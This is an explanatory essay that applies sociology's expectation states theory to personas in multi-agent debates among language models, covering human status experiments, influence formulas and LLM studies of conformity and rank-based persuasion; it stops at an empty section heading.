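# Expectation states theory and the influence of personas in groups of language models

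## Status, personas and deliberation among language models

Expectation states theory is a sociological account of why some members of a working group have more influence than others. According to *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), Joseph Berger and other sociologists developed it to explain why, when people of equal standing work on a task together, some soon speak and persuade more than the rest, and why the resulting order tends to follow gender, race or occupation even when these have no bearing on the task. The theory attributes the order to performance expectations, which are often unconscious anticipations of how good one member's contributions will be compared with another's.

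Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now also work in groups. Several instances, or running copies, of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Designers often give each instance an identity, or persona, such as a woman, a judge or a senior expert. Does a persona give an instance the influence that the theory predicts for a person with the same characteristic? If so, does that influence come from something like an expectation of competence, or only from compliance with the wording of a prompt?

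*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) describes a case in which the final answer followed the persona. Two instances of Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, one labelled "woman" and the other "man", discussed a multiple-choice question in particle physics. The "woman" instance began with option B, which was correct, and the "man" instance with option A. After three rounds, both gave B. The researchers then swapped the labels but kept the opening answers and arguments the same, so that "woman" now held A and "man" held B. Within two rounds, both gave A. This is a single pair of runs, chosen as an illustration, so it cannot establish a tendency.

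### Persona prompts and their uses

A persona prompt is the part of a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any question) that tells it whom to speak as. In Li and colleagues' prompt, the first sentence named the persona and the second asked for responses that mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. They also told each agent (a model instance together with its instructions) which persona its partner had. Without that step, the label could not work as a status cue, because the partner would never see it.

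Personas vary in how much detail they give. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, include prompts as short as "You are an experienced cardiologist". Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a role label such as "caregiver" is too vague on its own, and that a persona should also specify values, goals, responsibilities and relationships. Such detail may help build a convincing character, but it is a drawback in a test of status because each added detail could also explain the result.

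*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies and sorts the contents of personas into background (who the agent is and what it presumably knows), personality (how it argues) and stance (which position it must defend). Only background resembles a status characteristic in the sociological sense. If an agent instructed to be stubborn wins an argument, the instruction is enough to explain the result without a theory of status.

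Designers often assign personas to add variety, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and different identities may lead to different lines of reasoning. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 53.6% of debate designs give distinct personas to at least two participants. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate formats for legal reasoning, starts every session with three automatically generated expert personas to vary the reasoning. Designers also use personas to divide labour. In one phishing detector, separate agents inspect a page's code, address, text and branding. Other researchers use personas to simulate human groups. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, work with simulated debates on politics and city planning, where agents represent people with different interests and there is no answer key.

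People also assign expert personas because they hope an "expert" will answer better. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign such roles. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable improvement from expert personas on hard academic questions, and personas such as a layperson or a toddler often reduced accuracy. Xiao and colleagues scored answers by GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. Their best method of choosing an expert role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, and the overall average was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one. An expert persona can therefore make an answer sound more expert without making it more correct, and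 a partner who reads the answer may respond to how expert it sounds.

### How the instances deliberate

The usual format for deliberation among language models is multi-agent debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which three copies of one model first answer independently. In each later round, each copy receives the question, its own previous response and the other two's responses, then answers again. The main runs last three rounds.

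As in this design, all the agents run on the same underlying model in 81.5% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, so any difference in ability between "the expert" and "the trainee" comes from the prompt. Turn-taking varies more, with agents speaking simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and one after another in 42.4%. This matters in studies of status because an early answer can anchor later ones, giving the first speaker influence regardless of its label. To rule this out, Li and colleagues had all agents speak at once on the physics questions.

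A debate also needs a rule for stopping. Where the survey found an explicit rule, majority voting was the most common (46.4%), followed by talking until everyone converges (20.6%). *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework with three thresholds for agreement: half of the agents, 66%, or all. If the agents reach no decision before the rounds run out, the framework takes the first agent's solution, so this fallback favours the agent that speaks first. In many other designs, a separate judge agent reads the whole exchange and decides alone.

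### Counting influence

The simplest measure is how often the group ends up with a given agent's first answer. Li and colleagues call this the win rate and compute it only over debates that reach a consensus. Other measures count individual revisions. Barkett had two model instances rate how positive a film review is on a scale from 0 to 1, showed each the other's rating, and let both revise. An agent defers if it moves more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. The deference rate is the share of trials in which that happens, and the asymmetry is one agent's rate minus the other's. All moves above the threshold count equally, so if the partner's first rating is 0.90, moving from 0.60 to 0.62 counts as much as moving all the way to 0.90. Experiments with people usually report the opposite quantity, P(s), which is the probability that a person keeps an initial choice after learning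 that the partner disagrees.

These counts can give different results for the same conversation. In the first round of both baryon runs, each agent adopted the other's answer. A count of first-round deference would therefore be tied, although the "woman" agent's opening answer won both debates.

Li and colleagues define the conformity rate as the share of cases in which an agent with one persona adopts the position of an agent with another. They also split it into two parts by pairing each persona with a partner that has none. "Trustworthiness" is how often the partner adopts the position of the agent with the persona, and "insistence" is how often the agent with the persona keeps its own position. The split is useful because a persona can raise an agent's influence by changing how others respond to it or how it responds to them.

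In persuasion tasks, one agent tries to talk another out of a stated opinion, and researchers measure how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues judge success by the stance that the second agent declares. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) have GPT-5 read the conversation and judge whether the second agent was persuaded. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 83% of cases.

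For larger groups Pitre and colleagues credit an agent each time another agent moves closer to the stance it held one round earlier, with more credit when the mover gives good reasons. They turn the credits into shares *p* and compute how concentrated the shares are:

Asymmetry = 1 − H(*p*) / log *A*

Here *A* is the number of agents and H is entropy, which measures how evenly influence is shared. A group of three scores 0 if the shares are equal, about 0.42 if they are 80%, 10% and 10%, and 1 if one agent has all the influence. They use the measure because a consensus looks the same whether the group reasoned its way there or one member dominated. However, it may credit one agent with shifting another's opinion when a third agent, who shares the first agent's opinion, caused the shift.

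Sociologists also count who speaks most, because members the group expects more from get more chances to speak. This measure transfers poorly to groups of language models. Where the protocol gives every agent one message per round, all agents speak equally often, so a difference could appear only in the length of their messages, or in a format that lets agents or a moderator choose the next speaker.

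### Why raw rates mislead

Models differ widely in how readily they yield to a partner. Li and colleagues found that, without personas, an agent adopted its partner's answer in 82.7% of cases on GPT-4o and 40.8% on Gemini-1.5-Pro. Suppose someone pairs the two models, calls one agent "judge" and the other "clerk", and the rounded rates carry over to the mixed pair. The lower half of the table is based on the further assumption that the label "judge" lowers an agent's rate of yielding by 5 percentage points and "clerk" raises it by 5.

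| Invented case | Clerk yields | Judge yields | Gap in the judge's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels do nothing, judge on Gemini | 83% | 41% | +42 |
| Labels do nothing, judge on GPT-4o | 41% | 83% | −42 |
| Labels matter, judge on Gemini | 88% | 36% | +52 |
| Labels matter, judge on GPT-4o | 46% | 78% | −32 |

The labels have no effect in the first row, although that row on its own looks like strong deference to judges. Averaging over both assignments of the labels gives the true effect, a gap of 0 in the upper half and 10 points in the lower half.

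Even when the same model is used throughout, agents change some answers for reasons unrelated to their partner's identity. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured how often six small open-weight models switched to a wrong answer on questions they had first answered correctly. The models switched in 10.3% of cases when simply asked to check the answer again. They switched in 66.5% when shown six lines asserting a wrong answer with no speaker named, and in 79.4% when the same assertion came from a panel of experts. The expert label therefore added about 13 points, but a study with only the last condition might attribute the full 79.4% to it. Batra and colleagues guard against a related error by running the same agents for the same number of rounds without showing them each other's answers. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026)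 includes a neutral message that asks the agent to confirm or revise its estimate without expressing disagreement.

Experiments also need to control for agents' first answers, because a persona can change what an agent writes before the agents interact. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that adding an irrelevant name or favourite colour to a prompt lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that racial personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance by up to 19% on tasks to which race was irrelevant. If such an agent then loses a debate, its partner may have been responding to a bad argument rather than to the persona's status.

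Li and colleagues therefore generated the opening answers without personas and attached the labels afterwards. Each persona held the correct answer in half of the trials and the wrong one in the other half. This balance matters because GPT-4o's yielding rate without personas was 76.3% or 89.0%, depending on which agent began with the correct answer. The control is complete only for the first round. After that, the agents write their own replies under their personas, so a label can affect the outcome through the quality or tone of the text as well as through the partner's reaction to the label.

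### Status, power and authority

Status is esteem and the presumption of competence that comes with it. Power is control over outcomes that other people care about, and formal authority is a recognised right to decide. Doctors at a hospital meeting may listen to a retired surgeon because of her status alone, since she can neither dismiss anyone nor vote. The finance director has power over the same doctors through their budget, whatever they think of his judgement, and a chair with the casting vote has authority until her term ends. Expectation states theory concerns influence that comes from status. A trainee may yield to his boss because the boss probably knows better or because the boss can fire him. Both produce the same deference rate, but the theory describes only the first.

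Experiments with language models often do not separate competence from authority. Vijjini and colleagues use pairs such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or lab director and lab technician, and speak of "power status". Their human annotators saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of the pairs, which confirms that the pairs are hierarchical but does not show whether the difference is in competence, authority or both. Barkett calls one agent a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", so the first label implies both competence and authority. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* separates the two more clearly. In its design, the same kind of challenge to an auditor's estimate comes from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, or the client's chief financial officer, who is outside the audit firm's chain of command.

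Differences in vocabulary add to the difficulty. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses a scheme from 1959 in which expertise is a form of power, alongside legitimate position and personal appeal. Motger and colleagues use "authority" to mean whoever produces the final output of a debate, which may be the whole group. Readers have to look at an experiment's prompts to know what it varied.

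There are three competing interpretations of the experiments. The first is that models respond to status much as people do, treating a persona with rank, expertise or social advantage as more competent and giving its answers more weight. The second is that demographic advantage is reversed among models, so that labels such as "man" or "White", which tend to bring influence in human groups, reduce an agent's influence. The third is that models simply follow instructions about rank. When a prompt names a leader and a trainee, the agents take this as an instruction about who should defer, and they comply without forming any expectation about who is more competent.

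## How expectation states theory derives influence from status

To tell these interpretations apart, we need a precise account of what the theory predicts for people. The theory began with a puzzle from the early 1950s, when the social psychologist Robert Bales watched strangers of equal standing solve problems together. Over time, some members were invited to speak more often, contributed more, won more approval for what they said and influenced the decision more. *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) reports that these inequalities were so closely correlated that they amount to a single ranking, the group's power and prestige order. This order hardly changed once it had emerged.

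Where members already differed in status, the order seemed to appear at once and to match those differences. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971), a report that became a journal article in 1972, collects several examples. On the ward rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor took part more than the most aggressive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence than navigators, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong or the crew's task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture.

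According to the theory, members of a group need some basis for judging whose ideas are likely to be good. If they know nothing else about one another, they rely on what they believe about pilots and gunners in general. Sociologists use the term "status generalization" for this spread of a status difference to an unrelated task. The effect is weaker among people who know each other well. Among equals, expectations have to develop from the conversation itself.

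A status characteristic is an attribute with at least two states, one of which people value more highly and associate with greater competence. It is specific if the competence concerns a defined task, such as reading, and diffuse if it extends to general qualities such as intelligence. Gender, race and occupation are diffuse characteristics wherever people hold such beliefs about them. In their 1980 review, Berger and colleagues wrote that if sex and race ceased to be status characteristics by 2080, the theory would no longer apply to them. Researchers therefore have to establish, separately for each population, which attributes confer status and which of their states people value more highly.

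### Where the theory applies

The theory makes predictions only for groups that meet its scope conditions. Members must want to succeed at a shared task with better and worse outcomes, and they must think it right and necessary to consider one another's views. A jury meets both conditions. Opposing lawyers do not, because neither looks to the other for the right answer, and friends chatting over dinner have no shared task. Even within a jury, the theory covers only task-related behaviour: who is asked for their views, who contributes, whose contributions are praised and who gives way. Jokes and friendships partly follow a separate process.

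In the 1971 report, Berger and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Status may also shape behaviour when they are not met, but the theory makes no prediction about those cases. There is some evidence that the conditions matter. In work cited in the 1980 review, inequalities became larger and more stable the more members were oriented to a collective task.

### Five steps from a characteristic to behaviour

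The 1971 report dealt with two people who differed in exactly one characteristic. In 1977 Berger, Hamit Fisek, Robert Norman and Morris Zelditch published a five-step version of the theory for any number of people and characteristics.

A characteristic affects behaviour only if it is salient, meaning that group members use it as information about their situation. It becomes salient if it distinguishes the members or if they already connect it with the task. Two women assembling a bookcase know that they are both women, but this should affect what they do only if they think gender affects skill with tools. If a man replaces one of them, gender becomes salient even if neither person has ever connected it with skill with tools.

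The evidence on shared characteristics was contradictory at first. In an experiment described in the 1971 report, white college students learned that their partner was black, or that she attended the more prestigious Stanford University. The effect of race or education was weaker when they also learned that the partner was their own age, although age had nothing to do with the task. In later experiments by Murray Webster, sharing an unrelated characteristic made no difference, as the 1977 version assumes. A shared characteristic does make a difference when it is relevant to the task. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, reanalysed an experiment in which some partners had the same level of a relevant ability. A model that counted the shared ability fitted the results (p = 0.33, where a low value means a poor fit), while a model that ignored it did not (p = 0.04).

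The next step, called the burden of proof, is that people act as if a salient difference matters to the task unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The bomber crews had no evidence either way about whether pilots tell better stories, so the theory predicts that they would act as if pilots do. By contrast, a professor playing basketball with a student probably already believes that academic rank and athletic ability are unrelated, so the difference in rank should have no effect.

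James Moore tested this assumption with 85 junior college students, whose partners supposedly came from either a high school or Stanford. He told about half of them that students from the more advanced institution did better at the task and told the others nothing about it. Students in both groups yielded less to a high-school partner than to a Stanford partner, so those who weren't told of a link between institution and performance had assumed it themselves. The explicit statement made no significant difference.

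Sequencing covers what happens when people join or leave a group. Suppose an accountant discusses a hospital budget with a surgeon, and then a porter takes the surgeon's place. The accountant forms new expectations by comparing herself with the porter, but the expectations she formed while working with the surgeon still affect them as long as the task stays the same. Her influence over the porter may therefore differ from what it would have been if the two had started alone.

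The aggregation step combines several characteristics. If a male labourer works with a female professional, gender favours him and occupation favours her. According to the theory, both people combine these differences. For each person, they add up the favourable and unfavourable information separately, then set one total against the other. Within each total, every new item adds less than it would alone.

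The main rival assumption, balancing, is that people simplify the situation by ignoring information that doesn't fit. The labourer might then attend only to gender and the professional only to occupation. In *Consistent and inconsistent social characteristics and the determination of power and prestige* (1970), Berger and Fisek tested this with two invented abilities. People who scored high on one and low on the other resisted influence less than people who scored high on both and more than people who scored low on both, as we would expect if people combine the information.

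An experiment by Lee Freese and Bernard Cohen in 1973 seemed to support balancing, and sociologists argued about it for years. Balkwell found that its results fit either assumption. He also fitted both assumptions to two later experiments. The results favoured combining, but the evidence against balancing was clear in only one experiment (p < 0.05) and marginal in the other (p < 0.10). *Status Characteristics and Performance* (1992) proposes a narrower form of balancing, in which people use status only when they have no information about performance. This would matter for language models because agents in a debate can read each other's arguments, which give them at least some information about performance.

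The last step turns expectations into behaviour. A member's position in the group depends on expectation advantage, which is the expectation held for that member minus the expectation held for a partner. The theory predicts that a member at a disadvantage will ask the partner for ideas more often, offer fewer of their own, praise the partner's ideas more and give way more often when the two disagree.

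### Calculating the advantage

The 1977 version represents a group as a diagram in which paths, or chains of links, connect each person to success or failure at the task. Suppose a captain and a sergeant have to judge a picture. One path has four links and runs from the captain to high rank, then to general competence, ability at this task, and success. Another has five links and runs from the captain to high rank, across to its opposite, low rank, and then through low competence and low ability to failure. This second path also counts in the captain's favour, because being the opposite of someone likely to fail is a good sign. The sergeant has two corresponding paths of the same lengths, and both count against the sergeant.

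A path of length *i* has strength *f*(*i*), and shorter paths are stronger. Walker (1999), in *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures*, gives computer code for the 1977 function, which comes to:

*f*(*i*) = 1 − (1 − 0.1768)^(3^(4 − *i*))

This gives 0.177 for a path of length 4 and 0.063 for one of length 5, so the extra link removes almost two thirds of the strength. The paths in a person's favour combine as follows:

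*e*⁺ = 1 − (1 − *f*(*i*₁)) × (1 − *f*(*i*₂)) × …

Each path takes a share of whatever the earlier ones have left, which is why additional paths bring diminishing returns and the total never exceeds 1. The paths against a person combine in the same way with the sign reversed, giving *e*⁻. The person's expectation value *e* is the sum of *e*⁺ and *e*⁻. The final formula converts the difference between two people into the probability that one of them keeps an initial choice after a disagreement:

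P(s) = *m* + *q*(*e*_self − *e*_other)

Here *m* is the general tendency to stick to one's own choice, regardless of status, and *q* is how strongly expectations based on status affect that tendency. Whitmeyer (1998), in *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Symmetric Status Structures*, puts *m* at about 0.65 for college students and *q* typically between 0.10 and 0.15. When models differ in how readily they yield without any persona, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, they differ in *m*.

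When the two differ only in rank, the captain's expectation value is 1 − (1 − 0.177) × (1 − 0.063), or 0.228, and the sergeant's is −0.228. The captain's advantage is therefore 0.457. If *m* is 0.65 and *q* is 0.10, the captain keeps his choice in 69.6% of disagreements and the sergeant in 60.4%. By Whitmeyer's rule of thumb, a difference in P(s) must be at least 4 percentage points to be detectable in an experiment, so this 9-point difference should be.

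Suppose the two have also taken a test of some skill. If the skill has no known bearing on the task, it contributes paths of length 4 and 5, just as rank does. If it is the ability the task requires, the paths have lengths 2 and 3, because the chain runs directly from the person to the ability to the outcome. The table applies the formulas to each case, and minus signs mark paths that count against the captain.

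| What distinguishes the two | Captain's paths | Captain's *e* | Captain's P(s) | Sergeant's P(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 4, 5 | 0.228 | 69.6% | 60.4% |
| Rank, and captain better at an unrelated skill | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.405 | 73.1% | 56.9% |
| Rank, but sergeant better at an unrelated skill | 4, 5, −4, −5 | 0 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Rank, but sergeant better at the task itself | 4, 5, −2, −3 | −0.675 | 51.5% | 78.5% |

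Being better at an unrelated skill exactly cancels the sergeant's lower rank. If the captain is the better one, the gap between them widens by 7 points, less than the 9 that rank produced alone. In the last row, the more skilled sergeant leads in influence by 27 points. He would have led by 36 if the two had held the same rank, so his lower rank reduces his lead by a quarter even though rank has no bearing on the task.

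The strengths in the 1977 function came partly from experimental data, so some of its agreement with such data results from how it was constructed. Fisek, Norman and Max Nelson-Kilger later derived the strengths from theoretical assumptions, and James Balkwell proposed a third set. For the captain in the first row, the two later sets give a P(s) of 68.7% and 68.9%, within one percentage point of the original figure.

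Other refinements deal with cases that the basic version handles badly. Whitmeyer describes using fractional path lengths for information that comes through other people, such as what a partner seems to think of one's ability. In his worked example, contrary paths of length 4.8 and 5.8 lower an expectation value from 0.228 to 0.126 instead of cancelling it. The basic version also treats every difference as high versus low, so it predicts that a sergeant will defer to a general no more than to a captain. *Graded Status Characteristics and Expectation States* (2011) adds weights for characteristics with more than two ordered states.

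Walker extends the calculation to cases in which a characteristic is known for only one of the two people. In his example, their expectation values are 0.230 and −0.271, whereas a fully matched pair would have equal and opposite values. The same situation arises in tests of personas that pair an agent with a persona and one without, as Li and colleagues did to separate "trustworthiness" from "insistence".

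### Tests with people

The best-known test, which Berger and colleagues describe in the 1971 report, used 180 US Air Force staff sergeants. They worked in pairs behind partitions and communicated only through buttons and lights. On each trial they looked at a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones, judged whether it contained more black or white, learned their partner's choice and then chose again. The patterns were so ambiguous that the chance of answering "white" was close to 50%. The experimenters used the machine that relayed the choices to fabricate disagreements.

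The experimenters told each sergeant that his partner was either an airman third class, who ranked below him, or a captain, who ranked above him. They also said the partner came from a distant unit, so that no sergeant would think the partner was in his chain of command. They called the ability the task required "contrast sensitivity" and said it was unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. Some sergeants learned only the partner's rank. Others also learned that the partner had scored lower or higher than they had on the army's general classification test, in line with his rank. A third group was told all this and also that people with higher scores did better at contrast sensitivity.

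| What the sergeants knew | P(s), partner an airman | P(s), partner a captain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| Rank and test score | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Rank, score and the score's link to the task | 88% | 74% | 14 points |

The sergeants held out more against an airman in every row, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weakest for rank alone, where the gap is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, based on the standard deviations in the report, so chance could plausibly have produced it. The gaps in the other rows are about 2.7 and 4.1 standard errors. The middle row is therefore better evidence that an apparently irrelevant difference spreads to a new task, although those sergeants had a test score as well as a rank to judge by.

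Shortening the path to the task should also have increased yielding to the captain, but those figures barely changed. Berger and colleagues suggest that the extra information mattered in the other condition because many sergeants doubted that they differed in ability from younger enlisted men. Moore's experiment showed the opposite pattern, as explicit relevance had a stronger effect among students facing a better-educated partner. The two experiments only partly support the idea that shorter paths produce larger differences. An experiment by John Kervin supports it more directly, because a difference in the task ability itself produced more inequality than a difference in something only indirectly relevant.

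Many later studies used the same setting, so their results can be compared. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, carried out the first formal meta-analysis, covering 26 experiments. They found that effect sizes varied, sometimes widely, and that features with no theoretical importance, such as the use of video or computers, accounted for part of the variation. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, expanded the list to 28 experiments with 3,231 participants and gave estimates of *m* and *q* for each experiment.

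The estimate of *q* is positive in all 28, ranging from 0.005 to 0.220, so people with an expectation advantage consistently held out more. For a single irrelevant difference such as the captain's rank, the smallest value implies a gap of half a percentage point and the largest a gap of 20 points. The sergeants have the highest *m* on the list (0.789) and a low *q* (0.060), which suggests they were stubborn and not especially sensitive to status. With these two values, the formula gives 82% and 76% for rank alone. These are close to the observed 81% and 75%, but the analysts had estimated *m* and *q* from the same experiment.

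In a subset of 24 studies, Thye and Kalkhoff found that, compared with the original setting with buttons and lights, *q* was about 0.04 higher when participants introduced themselves over closed-circuit television and about 0.05 lower in a later computerised version. If changes of equipment can matter this much among people, there is little reason to expect the human values of *m* and *q* to carry over to language models. The direction of the effects and the way they combine can carry over.

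Researchers routinely drop participants who suspect a deception, misunderstand the instructions or take no interest in the partner's views, and in one study they dropped half. This could inflate the apparent effect of status by leaving only the people who respond to it. In the meta-analysis, studies with more exclusions had a lower *m*, meaning that the remaining participants yielded more in general, but *q* was unrelated to exclusions. The meta-analysis included only studies whose conditions the 1977 model could represent, so it estimates the size of the effect within that model and does not compare the model with other explanations.

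### Dominance, stereotypes and obedience

Dominance cannot explain why higher-status people have more influence in the standard setting. Participants there never see or hear each other, and a machine produces the partner's "choices", so participants cannot be giving way to a more assertive partner to avoid a confrontation. Dominance also explains behaviour in face-to-face groups poorly. In a study by Edwin Megargee that the 1980 review describes, people who scored high on a test of dominance emerged as leaders when paired with someone of their own sex, but dominant women paired with less dominant men did not. People with the same personality behaved differently depending on their partner, which fits a theory about relative expectations.

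Plain stereotyping is harder to separate from the theory. On a stereotyping account, the sergeants' belief that captains were cleverer is the whole explanation. Berger and colleagues would accept part of this, since their definition of a diffuse characteristic includes beliefs about general competence. The theory also explains how such beliefs affect tasks they are not about, and how several beliefs combine.

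Experiments with invented skills can test this addition, because nobody has stereotypes about such skills. In work by Freese described in the 1971 report, participants took a test of "meaning insight", supposedly the ability to tell which of two foreign words matches an English one. Freese told some of them that people with this ability were also good at predicting social behaviour, and others that such people were bad at it. All then did the rectangle task. Meaning-insight scores predicted who resisted a partner's influence only among participants who thought that people with one ability tended to have the other. In another experiment, participants earned either 25 or 10 cents a trial on the rectangle task, depending on their meaning-insight scores. This pay difference made the skill affect influence, even though the experimenters presented the pay scale as a makeshift arrangement. Stereotypes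 about social groups cannot explain either result. People seem to draw general conclusions about competence from whatever differences the situation makes prominent.

Obedience could still explain the result of the Air Force experiment. A sergeant may habitually defer to captains, regardless of how good he thinks their eyesight is, and this habit may persist even when the captain belongs to a distant unit and has no command over him. Moore's experiment weakens this explanation, because a junior college student owes no obedience to a Stanford student. Still, both experiments counted who yielded, and the researchers inferred the participants' expectations from those counts.

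Beliefs about who has a right to lead may also have their own effect on influence. Barbara Meeker and Patricia Weitzel-O'Neill argued that both sexes consider it legitimate for men, but not women, to compete for status, regardless of what they think of women's competence. The 1980 review cites an experiment in their support, in which women leading a group did more of the task when they were chosen by test score than by lottery, while the method of selection made no difference to how much men did. But a test score is also evidence of competence, so the experiment does not settle whether legitimacy or expected competence caused the difference.

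### Six predictions for groups of personas

Barkett based the film-review experiment on the 1972 design, with reviews in place of the rectangles. A review contains evidence about how positive it is, so the task is less ambiguous than the original. The partner's rating is also real, so the size of the disagreement varies from trial to trial, whereas the experimenters arranged the disagreements that the sergeants faced.

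Experiments of this kind can test the following predictions, provided that personas work among models as status characteristics do among people.

1. **A status advantage brings influence even when it is irrelevant to the task.** An agent with the more highly valued persona should prevail more often than its partner when both begin with equally good answers. If "man" loses to "woman", this contradicts the prediction only on the assumption that the model associates "man" with greater competence, which researchers would have to check separately.

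2. **Characteristics that bear on the task count for more.** On a problem in physics, "physicist" should bring more influence than an equally prestigious occupation that has nothing to do with physics. An agent with a relevant skill and a low-status persona should usually prevail over one with the opposite combination.

3. **A characteristic that all members share, and that is irrelevant to the task, has no effect.** Two agents that both have the persona "woman" should influence each other as much as two agents without personas do, unless the task is one that the model associates with gender.

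4. **Consistent cues add up with diminishing returns, and contrary cues offset each other.** Adding "professor" to an agent that already has one advantage should increase its influence, but by less than the same label would alone. If the added cue points the other way, the agent's influence should fall between those of agents with consistently high and consistently low status.

5. **The effect passes through expected competence.** A high-status agent should therefore both win over its partners more often and hold on to its own answer more often. A measure of how competent the agents expect each other to be should also predict who yields, and changing that expectation while leaving the labels in place should change the influence.

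6. **The effect needs a shared task and openness to others' views.** It should be clearest when the agents are looking for the best answer together. The theory gives no reason to expect it when they are competing, or when their prompts tell them to defend a fixed position.

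## The case that status carries over to personas with rank or expertise

Language models learn to predict human writing, which contains many examples of deference. Teachers take their proposals to the principal, and nurses ask the doctor before they act. A model that accurately predicts a nurse's replies to a doctor has to reproduce some of this deference, even if no one instructs it to. Titles are also a clue to accuracy, because a relevant expert is probably right more often than a passer-by. On this view, an agent called "principal" or "expert" should prevail over a partner called "teacher" or "member of the public".

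The argument contains two mechanisms. A model could defer to a high-ranking persona by copying the way subordinates talk, which requires no expectation about anyone's competence. It could also defer because it has learned to associate titles with accuracy, which is much closer to what the theory calls a performance expectation.

Models seem to pick up fairly subtle marks of rank. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. Vijjini and colleagues had pairs of agents of unequal rank plan a joint project and found the same difference in four of six models. With GPT-4.1, words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.66% of what the higher-ranking agent wrote and 2.32% of what its partner wrote. For words such as "we" and "our", the figures were 3.66% and 2.94%.

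### Persuasion between unequal ranks

The main evidence on influence comes from the same researchers. They chose 14 pairs of roles, including manager and employee, justice and lawyer, and bishop and priest. For each pair of roles, they drew about ten pairs of more detailed personas from a public collection. Some details were irrelevant, such as a teacher being a "Whig party sympathizer", but using many personas per role makes it less likely that the result depends on any one of them.

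Each conversation began with an argument and a sceptical reply taken from a collection of persuasive dialogues, and the agents then continued on their own. The persuader was the higher-ranking agent in one condition and the lower-ranking agent in the other. Vijjini and colleagues matched topics to occupations, such as education for principals and teachers, and dropped three pairs without a suitable topic. The GPT-5 judge distinguished partial from full persuasion, but human annotators agreed with its three-way judgments less than 70% of the time, so the researchers merged the partial and full categories.

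| Model | Success, lower-ranking persuader | Success, higher-ranking persuader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 points |

Higher-ranking persuaders did slightly better in all six models, though most of their successes were partial. After five turns with Qwen, for example, they had fully persuaded 9.5% of their partners, compared with 7.2% for lower-ranking persuaders.

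Within model families, larger models appeared less sensitive to rank. The gap fell from 4.1 to 3.3 points between the 7- and 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, and from 4.7 to 1.8 between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The fall from 6.1 to 1.6 between the two Llama models is less certain. The 1.6-point gap is based on the larger Llama having a success rate of 18.5% for higher-ranking persuaders, but the paper's breakdown by turn gives 22.5% after five turns. At that rate, the gap would be 5.6 points, close to the smaller model's 6.1.

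Vijjini and colleagues conclude that status matters most in the first few exchanges, but the gap shrank only slightly between turns 5 and 15, from 5.9 to 5.1 points with Qwen and from 2.9 to 2.8 with GPT-5. The gap's persistence fits the theory better than its decline does, because the order in human groups is so stable.

The researchers also tried to control the effect by defining "authority bias" in the prompt and asking for a high, low or zero degree of it. Asking for a high degree left GPT-5's gap at 2.5 points. Asking for none reduced it to 0.2 points, but success fell to 1.6% for lower-ranking persuaders and 1.8% for higher-ranking ones. The gap shrank because the agents were rarely persuaded by either rank, not because they had learned to weigh both ranks' arguments equally. With Qwen, asking for none left a gap of 4.4 points.

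If the effect comes from human text, later training should matter little. For each of two models, Vijjini and colleagues compared a version trained on example answers with one further trained on people's preferences between answers. The gap was 3.4 points before preference training and 3.8 after it in Mistral 7B, and 2.7 and 2.9 in OLMo 32B. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the effect. But both versions had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison cannot show that the effect was present before that training.

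### Labels for different kinds of authority

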